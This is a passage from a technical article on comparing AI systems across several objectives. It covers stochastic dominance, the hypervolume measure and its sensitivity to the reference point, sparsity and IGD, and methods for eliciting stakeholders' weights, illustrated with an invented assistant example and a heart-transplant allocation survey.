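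Comparing averages can also hide how scores vary between answers. Suppose one assistant scores 0.6 on privacy in every conversation, while another scores 1.0 in six out of ten and 0 in the rest. Their averages are equal, but the difference would matter greatly to a user who cannot tolerate a leak. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that compares whole distributions of scores. Roughly, system A dominates system B if their answers can be paired so that A's answer is at least as good as B's on every objective in every pair. The test tolerates small violations of this rule.

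Rioux and colleagues' test covers the objectives jointly, so it can detect whether the same answers fail on several of them. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) applied related tests to 12 models and eight metrics. It either combined the metrics into a portfolio or ranked the models on each metric and merged the rankings. Both methods produce a ranking more readily, but they require someone to decide how to combine the objectives, and avoiding that decision is the main attraction of dominance.

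When developers train each system several times, they can compare the resulting collections of fronts with *dominance ranking*, a statistical test described in *Quality Assessment of Pareto Set Approximations* (Zitzler, Knowles and Thiele, 2008).

### Shortlisting points from a large front

If the front is too large for anyone to review, an evaluator can present a few representative points. Boehmer and Wittmann (2026), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, compare three ways of choosing them. *Uniformity* keeps the chosen points as far apart as possible. *Coverage* minimises the largest distance from any point on the front to its nearest chosen point. Their own measure, *directed coverage*, counts only the objectives on which the omitted point is better than the chosen one. They give the example of two undominated points, (1, 0) and (0, ε), where ε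 is tiny. Choosing either point gives the same coverage, but choosing (1, 0) gives better directed coverage because omitting (0, ε) loses almost nothing.

Boehmer and Wittmann also show that improving a point can remove it from a shortlist chosen by uniformity or coverage, so a developer could be penalized for making a system better. Directed coverage does not have this flaw. On their test problems, shortlists chosen by the two older measures were typically more than 50 percent worse in terms of directed coverage.

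The choice of measure matters even in the invented example, where the front has only three distinct points. If the evaluator can show only two, uniformity selects A's extremes, (1.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.0). Directed coverage selects B's (0.7, 0.6) and A's private setting, (0.2, 1.0). It omits (1.0, 0.2) because B's point is only 0.3 worse on helpfulness and is better on privacy, but nine in ten stakeholders like the omitted point best. None of the three measures accounts for how many people want each point.

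## Computing and reading the hypervolume

Hypervolume can rank A against B where Pareto dominance cannot, because it reduces any set of operating points to one number, the volume of the region of score space that the points dominate, measured from a chosen *reference point*. With two objectives, this volume is an area that can be calculated by hand. The calculation doesn't use any stakeholder's weights, but it does depend on the reference point, and moving that point a short distance can change which system ranks first.

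### Adding up rectangles

In a plot with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and privacy on the vertical axis, the reference point is (0, 0). B's operating point, (0.7, 0.6), is at least as good on both objectives as every point in the rectangle between it and (0, 0). B's hypervolume is the area of that rectangle, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The hypervolume of a system with one operating point is therefore a product, like the score that Shi and colleagues used for efficiency and fairness.

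A system with several points has several overlapping rectangles. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines hypervolume as the measure of the union of these rectangles, so the overlap counts only once. A point that falls below the reference point on any objective has no rectangle, so it adds nothing.

To get the union right, the evaluator removes dominated points and sorts the rest by helpfulness, highest first. Each point then adds a rectangle whose width is its helpfulness and whose height is the amount by which its privacy exceeds that of the point before it. For a reference point (r₁, r₂) and sorted points (h₁, p₁), (h₂, p₂), …, (hₙ, pₙ), the hypervolume is

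HV = Σ (hᵢ − r₁)(pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁), with p₀ = r₂.

System A takes two steps:

| Operating point | Width | Height | Area added | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0.2, 1.0) | 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

C has only the point in the top row, so its hypervolume is 0.20. B comes first with 0.42, A second with 0.36 and C last.

A point's *contribution* is the hypervolume a set loses when that point is removed. A's private setting contributes 0.16, which is the whole difference between A and C. Contributions shrink as a set grows. B's point has a hypervolume of 0.42 on its own, but adding a setting with the same scores to A would raise A's hypervolume by only 0.20, to 0.56, because A already covers part of B's rectangle.

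With three objectives, the evaluator cuts the volume into slices along the third. Suppose A's helpful setting also scores 0.5 on politeness and its private setting scores 0.9. Up to a politeness of 0.5, both settings count, so the slice has a base of 0.36 and a volume of 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18. Between 0.5 and 0.9, only the private setting counts, so the slice has a base of 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2 and a volume of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The total is 0.26. Four objectives work the same way, with three-dimensional volumes as the bases of the slices.

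### Why it became the standard measure

Hypervolume is popular because it is *strictly monotonic*, meaning that if one set of points is better than another under set dominance, it has the larger hypervolume. If set P is better than set Q, it covers every point of Q, so the region that Q dominates lies inside the region that P dominates. P also has at least one point that no point of Q matches on every objective. P dominates a small box just below that point and Q does not, so P's hypervolume is strictly larger.

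The last step requires the unmatched point to be strictly better than the reference point on every objective. With a reference point of (0.2, 0.2), the rectangle for one of A's two settings has zero height, and the rectangle for the other has zero width. A and C then both score 0, although A is better than C. The guarantee holds only if the reference point is strictly below every operating point that should count.

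Bader and Zitzler (2008), in *HypE*, report that researchers seldom used hypervolume before 2003, when theoretical work began to draw attention to its strict monotonicity. By 2007, almost a quarter of the papers at the main conference on evolutionary multi-objective optimisation used or studied it. In 2020, Guerreiro and colleagues still knew of no strictly monotonic measure of a single set that was not based on hypervolume. Strict monotonicity also means that no set can have a larger hypervolume than the full Pareto front, so hypervolume is a sensible target for a search.

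A set that dominates another is guaranteed a larger hypervolume, but the converse doesn't hold, so B's 0.42 against A's 0.36 doesn't show that B is better than A. When two sets are incomparable, their hypervolume ranking is based on something other than dominance.

Hypervolume can also be used to shorten a long front, by choosing the few points that together cover the most area. From the three distinct points of A and B, the best pair is B's point and A's private setting, with an area of 0.50. A's two extremes cover only 0.36. Finding the best subset is computationally hard with three or more objectives, but Guerreiro and colleagues note that repeatedly adding the point that increases hypervolume the most always reaches at least 63 percent of the best subset's hypervolume, because a point's contribution never increases as others are added.

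### What more objectives cost

Exact computation is cheap for a few objectives and very expensive for many. Simple slicing takes time proportional to at most nᵐ⁻¹ for n points and m objectives. With ten objectives, doubling the number of points could multiply the work by 2⁹ = 512. Guerreiro and colleagues list faster methods:

| Objectives | Method | Growth in time with n points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slicing with stored intermediate results | n log n |
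| 4 | The same approach, extended | n² |
| m, at least 4 | Recursive division of the space; no public program | n^(m/3), times powers of log n |

All of these running times rise steeply with the number of objectives, m, in the worst case, and this is probably unavoidable. Computing hypervolume exactly is #P-hard, so no method can do it in time polynomial in m if, as is widely believed, P ≠ NP.

Computing time is rarely an obstacle when judging a finished AI system. A typical comparison has two or three objectives and a few dozen settings, which a laptop handles instantly. Computing time matters when a search algorithm recalculates hypervolume many thousands of times. In 2008, Bader and Zitzler called six or more objectives infeasible for such algorithms. By 2020, Li and colleagues considered the exact measure workable with more than ten objectives if the sets were not too large.

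When exact computation is too slow, the evaluator can estimate the hypervolume by *Monte Carlo sampling*. The evaluator draws random points in a box that stretches from the reference point to the best possible scores, and finds the share that at least one of the system's operating points dominates. Multiplying that share by the volume of the box gives the estimate. For A in a box with sides of 1, the true share is 0.36, and 10,000 samples give a standard error of √(0.36 × 0.64 / 10,000) = 0.0048, which is small enough to separate A from B. With 100 samples, the standard error would be 0.048, nearly as large as the gap between them.

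Sampling becomes less accurate, relative to the volume being estimated, when a system dominates only a tiny part of the box. A single operating point that scores 0.5 on each of ten objectives dominates 0.5¹⁰ of the box, or about a thousandth. About ten of 10,000 samples would land in that region, and the estimate would typically be off by about 30 percent. Bader and Zitzler accept such errors because their search algorithm only has to rank candidates. An evaluator who publishes a hypervolume should also report its sampling error.

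### How the reference point can pick the winner

Moving the reference point from (0, 0) to (−0.5, −0.5) puts A ahead of B, even though the systems themselves haven't changed. B's rectangle becomes 1.2 × 1.1 = 1.32. A's first rectangle is 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05 and its second adds 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, for a total of 1.61.

A short formula explains the reversal. If every score is at least zero and the reference point moves down by t on both objectives, the new hypervolume is

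HV(−t, −t) = HV(0, 0) + t × (best helpfulness + best privacy) + t².

The t² term is the same for every system, so the middle term decides the ranking once t is large. A's best scores add up to 2.0, although they come from different settings, and B's add up to 1.3. A's hypervolume minus B's is 0.7t − 0.06, so A ranks higher once t exceeds about 0.086. Moving the reference point further away therefore shifts the advantage from systems that offer compromises to systems with extreme settings.

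Some conventions for placing the reference point use the *range* of the front, which is the difference between the best and worst scores on it for each objective. In the invented example, both objectives run from 0.2 to 1.0 on the front.

| Rule | Reference point | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst scores on the front | (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Worst scores less a tenth of the range | (0.12, 0.12) | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
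| Zero on both scales | (0, 0) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| A fixed point below both scales | (−0.5, −0.5) | 1.61 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Worst scores less the whole range | (−0.6, −0.6) | 1.92 | 1.56 | 1.28 |

Li and colleagues published a similar reversal between two sets of points on objectives where lower is better. One set has two boundary points, (0, 5) and (5, 0). The other has four inner points, (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). With a reference point of (6, 6), the inner points have the larger hypervolume, 19 to 11. With (11, 11), the boundary points have the larger hypervolume, 96 to 94. In an example by Li and Yao, moving the reference point from (11, 9) to (10, 11) reversed the order of two sets by changing one hypervolume from 44 to 48 and the other from 40 to 49.

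Li and colleagues suggest using this sensitivity to express a preference. Someone who wants extreme solutions can place the reference point far away, for instance a whole range beyond the worst scores on the front. In their own example, that rule puts the reference point at (10, 10), where both sets score exactly 75, so it does not favour the extreme set.

Li and colleagues find no consensus on where to put the reference point when people have no clear preference. People commonly set it a tenth of the range beyond the worst scores. A newer proposal makes this margin depend on the number of points in the set. With two objectives, the margin is the range divided by one less than the number of points, so it is a tenth of the range for 11 points and half for three. With three objectives, it is a fifth of the range for 21 points.

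For an AI evaluation, it makes more sense to choose the reference point by what the scores mean. If stakeholders agree that privacy below 0.3 is unacceptable, the point can be set at 0.3 on privacy. With the point at (0, 0.3), C scores 0, A scores 0.14, all of it from its private setting, and B scores 0.21. The evaluator should fix the point before seeing any results, then report whether other reasonable choices would change the ranking.

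### Why published numbers don't compare

The choice of reference point varies between papers and sometimes within one. *APEX* (2026) presents a method for training the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 on four objectives at once: legible text, a model's prediction of which images people prefer, freedom from visual defects, and beauty. Its main comparison measures hypervolume from the base model's scores before training. Its analysis of training progress and its tests of which parts of the method matter use a lower point, based on performance early in training.

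In the main comparison, APEX has a hypervolume of 4.49 × 10⁻⁵, about eleven times the 0.41 × 10⁻⁵ of a model trained with fixed, equal weights. Measured from the early-training point, the same published scores would give about 89 × 10⁻⁵ and 38 × 10⁻⁵, a ratio of 2.3 to one. A specialist model trained only on legible text has a hypervolume of 0 in the main comparison because it scores slightly below the base model on beauty and on freedom from defects (4.06 against 4.07). Its hypervolume would be about 19 × 10⁻⁵ if measured from the early-training point.

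Neither choice is wrong. Measuring from the base model makes any loss relative to it visible, which suits a paper about improvement. In the comparison with the eleven-fold lead, each model has one operating point, so its hypervolume is the product of four small gains. A tiny gain on one objective shrinks the whole product, so the eleven-fold lead does not mean that users would find the images eleven times better.

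According to Li and colleagues, some software-engineering studies set the reference point at the worst value that any method reached in any run. The comparison between two systems can then depend on a third. Suppose the scores came from reward models and could be negative. Adding an assistant that scored (−0.3, −0.3) would move the reference point there, and A would overtake B by 1.05 to 0.90, although nobody would choose the new assistant.

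Tang, Liang and Li (2026), in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, compared four search algorithms on problems such as route planning, with up to 5,000 variables. A reference point near the best solutions would have left only the strongest algorithm with a hypervolume above zero. They instead generated random solutions, took the undominated ones and, for objectives where higher is better, set the point a tenth of the range below the worst of them. This allows the hypervolume to measure weak methods, but it also puts the point far from the strong methods' solutions, which gives extreme solutions more weight.

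Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, say that hypervolumes measured from changing reference points are very hard to compare. They add that a hypervolume on its own does not show how well a set approximates the front. Their alternative is the *approximation ratio*, the smallest factor by which a set's scores would have to be multiplied to cover the whole front. In the invented example, the ratio is 1.67 for B, 3 for A and 5 for C. The ratio needs no reference point, but it requires scores with a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to every score changes it.

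Friedrich and colleagues also prove a result that supports using hypervolume. For straight fronts and one family of curved ones, among sets of points that include both extremes of the front, the set with the largest hypervolume also has the best approximation ratio. Comparing hypervolume values between studies is more of a problem than using hypervolume within one study with a fixed reference point.

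Percentage leads in hypervolume are also harder to compare when the number of objectives differs. If one single-point system is 10 percent further above the reference point than another on every objective, its hypervolume is 21 percent larger with two objectives, 33 percent larger with three and 159 percent larger with ten. A paper that reports a percentage lead should therefore publish the score vectors and the reference point, so that others can recompute the hypervolume from a common point.

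### Changing an objective's scale

Multiplying all scores on one objective by a positive constant does not change any hypervolume ranking, as long as the reference point's value on that objective is multiplied by the same constant. If helpfulness runs from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, every rectangle becomes 100 times wider, and the hypervolumes measured from (0, 0) become 36, 42 and 20. Adding a constant to both the scores and the reference point does not change the hypervolumes. An evaluator can therefore combine a percentage with a reward-model score without first deciding how many points of one are worth a point of the other, as a linear utility would require.

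Rescaling an objective without moving the reference point can change the result. With the reference point at (−0.1, −0.1), A beats B by 0.57 to 0.56. If helpfulness is rescaled to 0–100 and the reference point stays at (−0.1, −0.1), B wins by 49.1 to 46.1, because −0.1 is almost zero on the new scale.

Hypervolume is also sensitive to rescaling that stretches some parts of a scale more than others. Taking the square root of every privacy score preserves their order, so it changes no dominance relation. But it raises the privacy scores of A and C from 0.2 to 0.45 and B's from 0.6 to 0.77, and A then overtakes B by 0.558 to 0.542 with the reference point at (0, 0). Evaluators make this kind of choice whenever they choose between a raw reward-model score and a probability computed from it, or between a leak rate and its logarithm.

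### The weights nobody chose

Hypervolume takes no weights as an input, but it is mathematically equal to an average over imaginary stakeholders. Zhang, in *Optimal Scalarizations for Sublinear Hypervolume Regret*, uses an identity from earlier work with Golovin to show this. Imagine standing at the reference point and looking out in a random direction between the two axes. The direction is a pair of positive numbers (λ₁, λ₂) with λ₁² + λ₂² = 1, and every angle is equally likely. Let r(λ) be the distance to the edge of the region that the system dominates. A thin wedge of that region has an area of half its squared length times its angle. Adding up the wedges over a quarter-turn, which is an angle of π/2, gives

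HV = (π/4) × the mean of r(λ)² over all directions,

where

r(λ) = max over the system's points of min((h − r₁)/λ₁, (p − r₂)/λ₂).

With more objectives, the constant changes and the distance is raised to the power m instead of 2.

Each direction can be read as a person who wants helpfulness and privacy in a fixed ratio and gets no benefit from a surplus of either. For the person who wants equal amounts, λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.707. Measured from (0, 0), the squared distance for this person is 0.72 under B but only 0.08 under A, because each of A's settings is poor on one objective. The hypervolume calculation uses whichever of A's settings is better for each person, whether or not the real system would follow a request for it.

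B reaches further than A in 62 percent of directions from the reference point (0, 0), but A reaches further in 70 percent of directions from (−0.5, −0.5). Moving the reference point replaces one imaginary population with another. Multiplying an objective's scale by a positive constant can change both these shares and the sizes of the leads, but the changes offset each other, so the ranking by hypervolume stays the same.

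Unlike any of these people, the stakeholders in the invented example have linear utilities. Both groups prefer A, but hypervolume measured from the reference point (0, 0) ranks B first.

Comparing small improvements also shows the implied weights. Measured from (0, 0), A's hypervolume would rise by 0.008 if its helpful setting gained 0.01 on privacy, but by only 0.002 if that setting gained 0.01 on helpfulness. Hypervolume therefore weights privacy four times as heavily as helpfulness at that setting, while the nine in ten stakeholders who would choose it value helpfulness more than twice as highly as privacy. Measured from (−0.5, −0.5), the two gains would add nearly the same amount, 0.008 for privacy and 0.007 for helpfulness.

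Li and colleagues describe hypervolume's built-in preference as one for *knee points*, where a small further gain on one objective would mean a large loss on another. That can be a reasonable default for a buyer with no strong views, but it can be badly wrong for one with a firm requirement. They give an example from software testing, with two sets of test suites that trade the share of code tested against cost. The first set has a hypervolume of 0.77 and includes a suite that costs nothing and tests nothing. The second has a hypervolume of 0.43. A buyer who insists on testing all the code, and only then wants low cost, should choose from the second set, because its complete suite costs 450, compared with 500 in the first.

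### Choosing the weights openly

Bader and Zitzler named this hidden preference as one of the two main drawbacks of hypervolume, alongside the cost of computing it. *Weighted hypervolume* replaces it with a stated one. Some regions of score space count for more than others, and the evaluator adds up the weight of the dominated region instead of its plain area. For a weight function w whose total over the space is one, the weighted hypervolume of a set S is

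HV_w(S) = ∫ w(z) · [S dominates z] dz,

where the bracket equals 1 if some point in S is at least as good as z on every objective, and 0 otherwise. If w is positive everywhere above the reference point, strict monotonicity survives. If w is zero in some region, the measure ignores any improvement that only adds area there.

In *Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume*, Auger, Bader and colleagues (2009) propose two families of weight functions. The first emphasizes one objective, with a weight that grows exponentially towards that objective's best values and doesn't vary with the other objectives. The second uses a bell-shaped weight around a *preference point*, a score vector the user would like to reach, and stretches it in a direction the user chooses. Evaluators can mix several of these functions in any proportions.

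Auger and colleagues also show how to estimate the measure with little computation. They draw random points in proportion to the weight function and count the share that the system dominates. The error bound is the same as for ordinary hypervolume, however concentrated the weights are. They used 10,000 samples at a time in a search algorithm and tested it on problems with up to 25 objectives.

In the invented example, an evaluator might put nine tenths of the weight in a tight cluster around (0.9, 0.1), for the stakeholders who care mainly about help, and the other tenth in a tight cluster around (0.1, 0.9). A dominates both clusters and scores close to 1. B falls short of 0.9 on both objectives, so it dominates neither cluster and scores close to 0. C dominates only the larger cluster and scores about 0.9. Readers can now inspect the weights, but C still scores high while offering almost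 nothing to one stakeholder in ten.

B's score is also too low, since the larger group gets a utility of 0.67 from it. Wider clusters would give B some credit, but there is no rule for choosing their width. A weight function describes which combinations of scores matter, while preference weights describe how much each objective matters, and converting one into the other takes further assumptions. Auger and colleagues say that mixtures of their functions can represent a wide range of preferences, but not every preference.

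### Sparsity and inverted generational distance

*Sparsity*, often reported alongside hypervolume, describes how far apart a system's operating points are. A common definition in multi-objective reinforcement learning is the sum, over all objectives, of the squared gaps between consecutive sorted scores, divided by the number of points minus one. Lower values mean the available trade-offs are more closely spaced. A's two settings are 0.8 apart on each objective, so its sparsity is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. Adding a setting with B's scores would reduce it to 0.33.

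Sparsity can reveal a large gap in the middle of a front even when a distant reference point means the gap barely affects the hypervolume. But sparsity does not measure quality, so a system with twenty almost identical bad settings has a sparsity near zero. For a system with one point, such as B or C, the formula divides by zero, and software that returns 0 in this case would give both a perfect score. Li and colleagues similarly criticize *spacing*, a measure of how evenly points are distributed, because points can be evenly spaced within a tiny area that nobody wants.

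*Inverted generational distance* (IGD) measures how close a system comes to every part of the front. The evaluator takes a set of reference points that represents the front, finds the distance from each one to the system's nearest operating point, and averages these distances. A lower score is better. If the reference set consists of the three distinct points of A and B, A scores 0.17, B 0.38 and C 0.54. A scores best because it matches two of the three points exactly.

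IGD is also biased towards some sets of points over others. Li and colleagues compare two knee points with three evenly spread points on the same front, where lower objective scores are again better. The knee points have the higher (better) hypervolume, 71.0 against 45.5, but the evenly spread points have the lower (better) IGD, 1.433 against 2.154. IGD also depends on the units of each objective, because it combines differences on several objectives into one distance. It can even rate a dominated set above the set that dominates it. A modified version, IGD⁺, avoids that error by counting only the objectives on which the system falls short.

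The reference set causes more trouble in practice. Nobody knows the true front of what an AI system could achieve, so evaluators usually build the set from the systems they are comparing. In another example by Li and colleagues, one set of points has a better (lower) IGD than a second, 1.41 against 2.12. When a third set similar to the second is added, its points enter the reference set, and the second set then has the better IGD, 1.72 against 1.82. A developer could therefore improve the IGD of its systems by submitting several similar ones.

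## Asking stakeholders for their weights

Unlike dominance and hypervolume, regret requires each stakeholder's preference weights. Few people think of their values as numbers that sum to one, so the evaluator has to ask questions they can answer and infer the weights from their responses. Different questions can produce different weights.

### Rating the objectives

The quickest method is *direct rating*, in which each stakeholder splits 100 points among the objectives. Someone who gives 60 points to helpfulness and 40 to privacy has weights (0.6, 0.4).

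In the *analytic hierarchy process*, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty published in 1977, the stakeholder compares every pair of objectives, saying which matters more and by what factor. Six objectives require 15 comparisons. If the stakeholder says that helpfulness is twice as important as privacy, privacy three times as important as humour, and helpfulness six times as important as humour, the weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). People's answers are rarely this consistent. If the last answer were four instead of six, the method would give compromise weights of about (0.56, 0.32, 0.12).

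US transplant authorities used this process for the scoring rule that now ranks patients for donor lungs, and they are considering a similar rule for hearts. Zilberstein and colleagues quote the official description, in which participants see two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decide which is more important "if all else is considered equal". The question omits the size of the difference in distance. A participant could sensibly consider blood type more important than an extra 50 miles but less important than an extra 1,000.

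### Why weights need scales

With direct rating, the same weights can also favor different systems depending on how the scores are scaled. Suppose a stakeholder states weights of (0.6, 0.4), and an evaluator uses them to compare System B, at (0.7, 0.6), with System C, at (1.0, 0.2). On the original scales, C wins by 0.68 to 0.66. A second evaluator compares the same systems but rescales privacy, the second score, so that its observed range of 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0 to 1. B's privacy score is now 1 and C's is 0, so B wins by 0.82 to 0.60 with the same weights.

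The rescaling makes every original point of privacy count 2.5 times as much. To preserve the stakeholder's preferences, the second evaluator would have to multiply the privacy weight by 0.4, the width of the old range, and then make the weights sum to one again. The weights would then be about (0.79, 0.21), and C would score higher, 0.79 to 0.76.

Scaling to the observed range also makes the result depend on which systems are compared. Adding System A widens the range of privacy scores to 0.2–1.0, which lowers B's rescaled privacy score from 1 to 0.5 and shrinks B's lead over C from 0.22 to 0.02.

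Decision analysts often ask for weights using *swing weighting*. The evaluator fixes a range for each objective and asks how much the stakeholder would value going from the bottom to the top of one range, compared with doing the same for another. The weights have a definite meaning if the evaluator publishes the ranges with them.

### Comparing whole outcomes

In a third method, the evaluator describes two outcomes, each with a number for every objective, and asks which one the stakeholder prefers, rather than asking how important each objective is. Each answer rules out some weights. An adaptive questionnaire uses the answers so far to choose the next pair, so that each new answer rules out as many of the remaining weights as possible.

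With two objectives, the only unknown is w, the weight on helpfulness, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a stakeholder's true value is 0.7. At each step, the evaluator offers two outcomes that the stakeholder would value equally if w were at the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Outcomes offered (helpfulness, privacy) | They tie at | Stakeholder picks | Range left for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.6) | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.5 to 1 |
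| (0.6, 0.2) or (0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| (0.7, 0.2) or (0.4, 0.7) | 0.625 | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.625 to 0.75 |

Every answer halves the range, so ten answers would narrow w to within about 0.001.

With six objectives, the possible weights fill a five-dimensional region. Zilberstein and colleagues find a central point of that region and construct two outcomes that score equally under the weights at that point. They choose a pair that differs along the direction in which the remaining weights are most uncertain. The stakeholder's preference between the two cuts the region near its centre and rules out a large part of it, though not exactly half. If the stakeholder finds the two too close to choose between, only a thin slice of the region remains, where the outcomes score almost equally.

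This cutting procedure works well at first but can stall before the weights are precise, and the number of questions it will need can't be known in advance. After at most 30 questions, the algorithm therefore switches to a second procedure with a proven limit on the number of questions. It starts from a list of millions of hypothetical outcomes, all at the same distance from zero, so that none dominates another. The scores of the stakeholder's favourite outcome on this list are in the same proportions as their weights, so finding the favourite also finds the weights. The algorithm has the stakeholder rank a small random sample through pairwise questions, discards every outcome that the ranking rules out as the favourite, and repeats this until few are left.

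In simulations with six objectives, the combined method usually needed a few dozen questions to determine the weights, while 250 random questions were not enough. A rival method needed about as few questions as the combined method, but when the simulated answers contained errors, the combined method's estimates were 30 percent closer to the true weights.

### Decisions or outcomes

Questions about individual decisions are more common than questions about outcomes. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, showed people two hypothetical kidney patients and asked which should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including dependent children, expected years of life gained, alcohol use and past violent crimes. For a chatbot, the equivalent is to show two replies to one prompt and ask which is better.

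Zilberstein and colleagues argue that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone who wants fewer deaths on the waiting list has to guess which patient to favour, although a computer could work that out far better. They think stakeholders should say what the system ought to achieve over the long run and leave the choice of policy to an optimizer.

Some values also go undetected when people judge one case at a time. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) describe two people, a and b, and two identical goods that a rule must hand out one at a time. An egalitarian wants each person to get one. If asked who should get the first good, the egalitarian can only reply that it depends on who gets the second. Across all possible rules, the reasons for choosing a or b cancel exactly, so the answers do not reflect the egalitarian's main concern.

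Suppose the respondent gives a weight of 0.9 to equal shares and 0.1 to helping family, and a is a relative. The answers show only the preference for family, so a learning algorithm would infer a rule that gives both goods to a. By the respondent's own weights, that rule is worth 0.1, while an equal split is worth 0.95. More answers of the same kind would not help. Flanigan and Si prove that such comparisons cannot reveal the weight on a priority whose reasons cancel in this way.

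Asking about decisions is still worthwhile because they are concrete, and people can judge them without interpreting statistics. Asking about them can also reveal considerations that no objective covers, such as the view that a patient's criminal record should be irrelevant. If what a person wants in one case doesn't depend on what happens in the others, the evaluator needs only their case-by-case answers. Such independence is plausible for privacy in an AI assistant, since leaking a medical record is bad whatever happens in other conversations. It is much less plausible for fairness in allocating donor hearts.

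To calculate regret, the evaluator needs weights on the columns of the score table, and each column is a system-wide result. The evaluator can therefore use weights from questions about outcomes directly, but not weights on patients' ages or drinking habits.

### What the heart-transplant participants wanted

Zilberstein and colleagues used their questionnaire to learn what people want from the US system for allocating donor hearts. In one question, option B offered an average of 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and 692 fewer deaths a year among people waiting. But 95 fewer patients a year would get a transplant within a year of joining the list, and the transplant rate for patients from poor communities would fall by 5.5 percentage points. Participants could choose either option or answer "too close to call".

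The 26 participants came from academic communities and each answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The objectives and their average weights are below. The standard deviation measures how much the weights varied between participants.

| Objective | Range of the scale | Mean weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 years | 0.37 | 0.17 |
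| Survival for a year among listed patients without a transplant | 50 to 100% | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Listed patients who get a transplant within a year | 40 to 100% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients | 20 to 80% | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 20 to 80% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Distance travelled per heart (less is better) | 0 to 1,000 miles | 0.04 | 0.04 |

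Dividing each weight by its range gives the value of one unit, which lets us compare the objectives. A weight of 0.37 divided by 17 years is about 0.022 per year, and 0.28 divided by 50 percentage points is 0.0056 per point. An extra year of life per heart is therefore worth about as much as 3.9 percentage points of survival on the waiting list.

The ranges also affect which objective appears most important. Years of life mattered most only in a comparison between the full ranges that the researchers chose. If the scale for years of life had run from 5 to 13.5 instead of 5 to 22, the same average preferences would have given it a weight of 0.23, and survival on the waiting list would have come first with 0.34.

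The weight on biologically disadvantaged patients needs a closer look. These patients have blood type O, or antibodies against more than half of potential donors, so a compatible heart is hard to find. The standard deviation of 0.16 is larger than the mean of 0.10. Because weights cannot be negative, such a spread is possible only if most participants gave the objective little weight and a few gave it a great deal. A short calculation puts a floor under the largest weight. For non-negative numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the largest is at least

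μ + σ²/μ = 0.10 + 0.0256/0.10 ≈ 0.36.

Allowing for rounding, at least one participant put about a third of their total weight on an objective with a low average weight. With only 26 participants, that average is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.03.

To test the weights, the researchers asked each participant ten more randomly chosen questions and checked whether the weights predicted the answers. The predictions were correct 75.8 percent of the time, compared with about half for random guessing. When a participant answered "too close to call", the test counted the prediction as correct only if the weights gave an exact tie. Excluding the 12 answers of this kind raises agreement to 80.0 percent.

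Most of the failures involved pairs of outcomes with similar utilities. Agreement reaches 91.2 percent if an answer also counts as agreement when the weights put the rejected outcome ahead by no more than 0.1 in utility. An allowance that large would raise agreement for any set of weights, though, so 75.8 percent is the fairer figure. At that level, the weights are good enough to describe what these participants broadly wanted, but a policy that wins by a small margin under one person's estimated weights may not be the one that person would choose.

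### Who was missing

Of the 26 participants, 14 had doctorates, 16 were aged 35 or under, and 15 lived in the north-eastern United States. Only one lived in the South. Zilberstein and colleagues do not report whether any were heart patients, relatives of donors or transplant clinicians. They note that 26 is comparable to the number of large US transplant centres, but the participants were not chosen to represent those centres. The survey demonstrates that the method works on real people, but it is weak evidence of what the people affected by heart allocation want.

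Another 22 people started the questionnaire but stopped after an average of 8.3 questions. The researchers excluded them, so the published weights come from only 26 of the 48 people who started. If those who left were busy, excluding them does little harm beyond shrinking the sample. But if they left because they found the trade-offs repugnant or impossible to judge, the remaining participants are unusually comfortable trading one objective for another, and the weights' test results look better than they should.

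An evaluator can still use partial answers. Eight comparisons rule out many possible weights but leave a wide range, which the evaluator can report in full. Comparing the early answers of people who left with those of people who stayed would also show whether the two groups wanted different things.

### Do linear weights describe people's preferences?

A user might reject any assistant that scores below 0.5 on privacy and otherwise want as much help as possible. This user would choose an assistant with (helpfulness, privacy) scores of (0.6, 0.6) over one with (1.0, 0.4), which implies a weight on helpfulness below one third. The same user would choose (0.9, 0.6) over (0.7, 0.9), which implies a weight above 0.6. No linear weights fit both choices, even though the user followed the same rule both times.

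*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that how well linear models fit human decisions varies greatly with context, and proposes models built from the rules of thumb that people actually use. For example, someone might choose between two patients based on the single most important difference and ignore everything else.

Zilberstein and colleagues, however, found evidence in favor of linear weights when they compared them with language models, which can in principle pick up a threshold or an absolute priority that linear weights would miss. On the validation questions of the 13 participants who had explained their answers in writing, the linear weights were right 82.3 percent of the time. The three language models were right between 64.6 and 73.1 percent of the time on their own, and at most 79.2 percent when they were also given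 the linear prediction.

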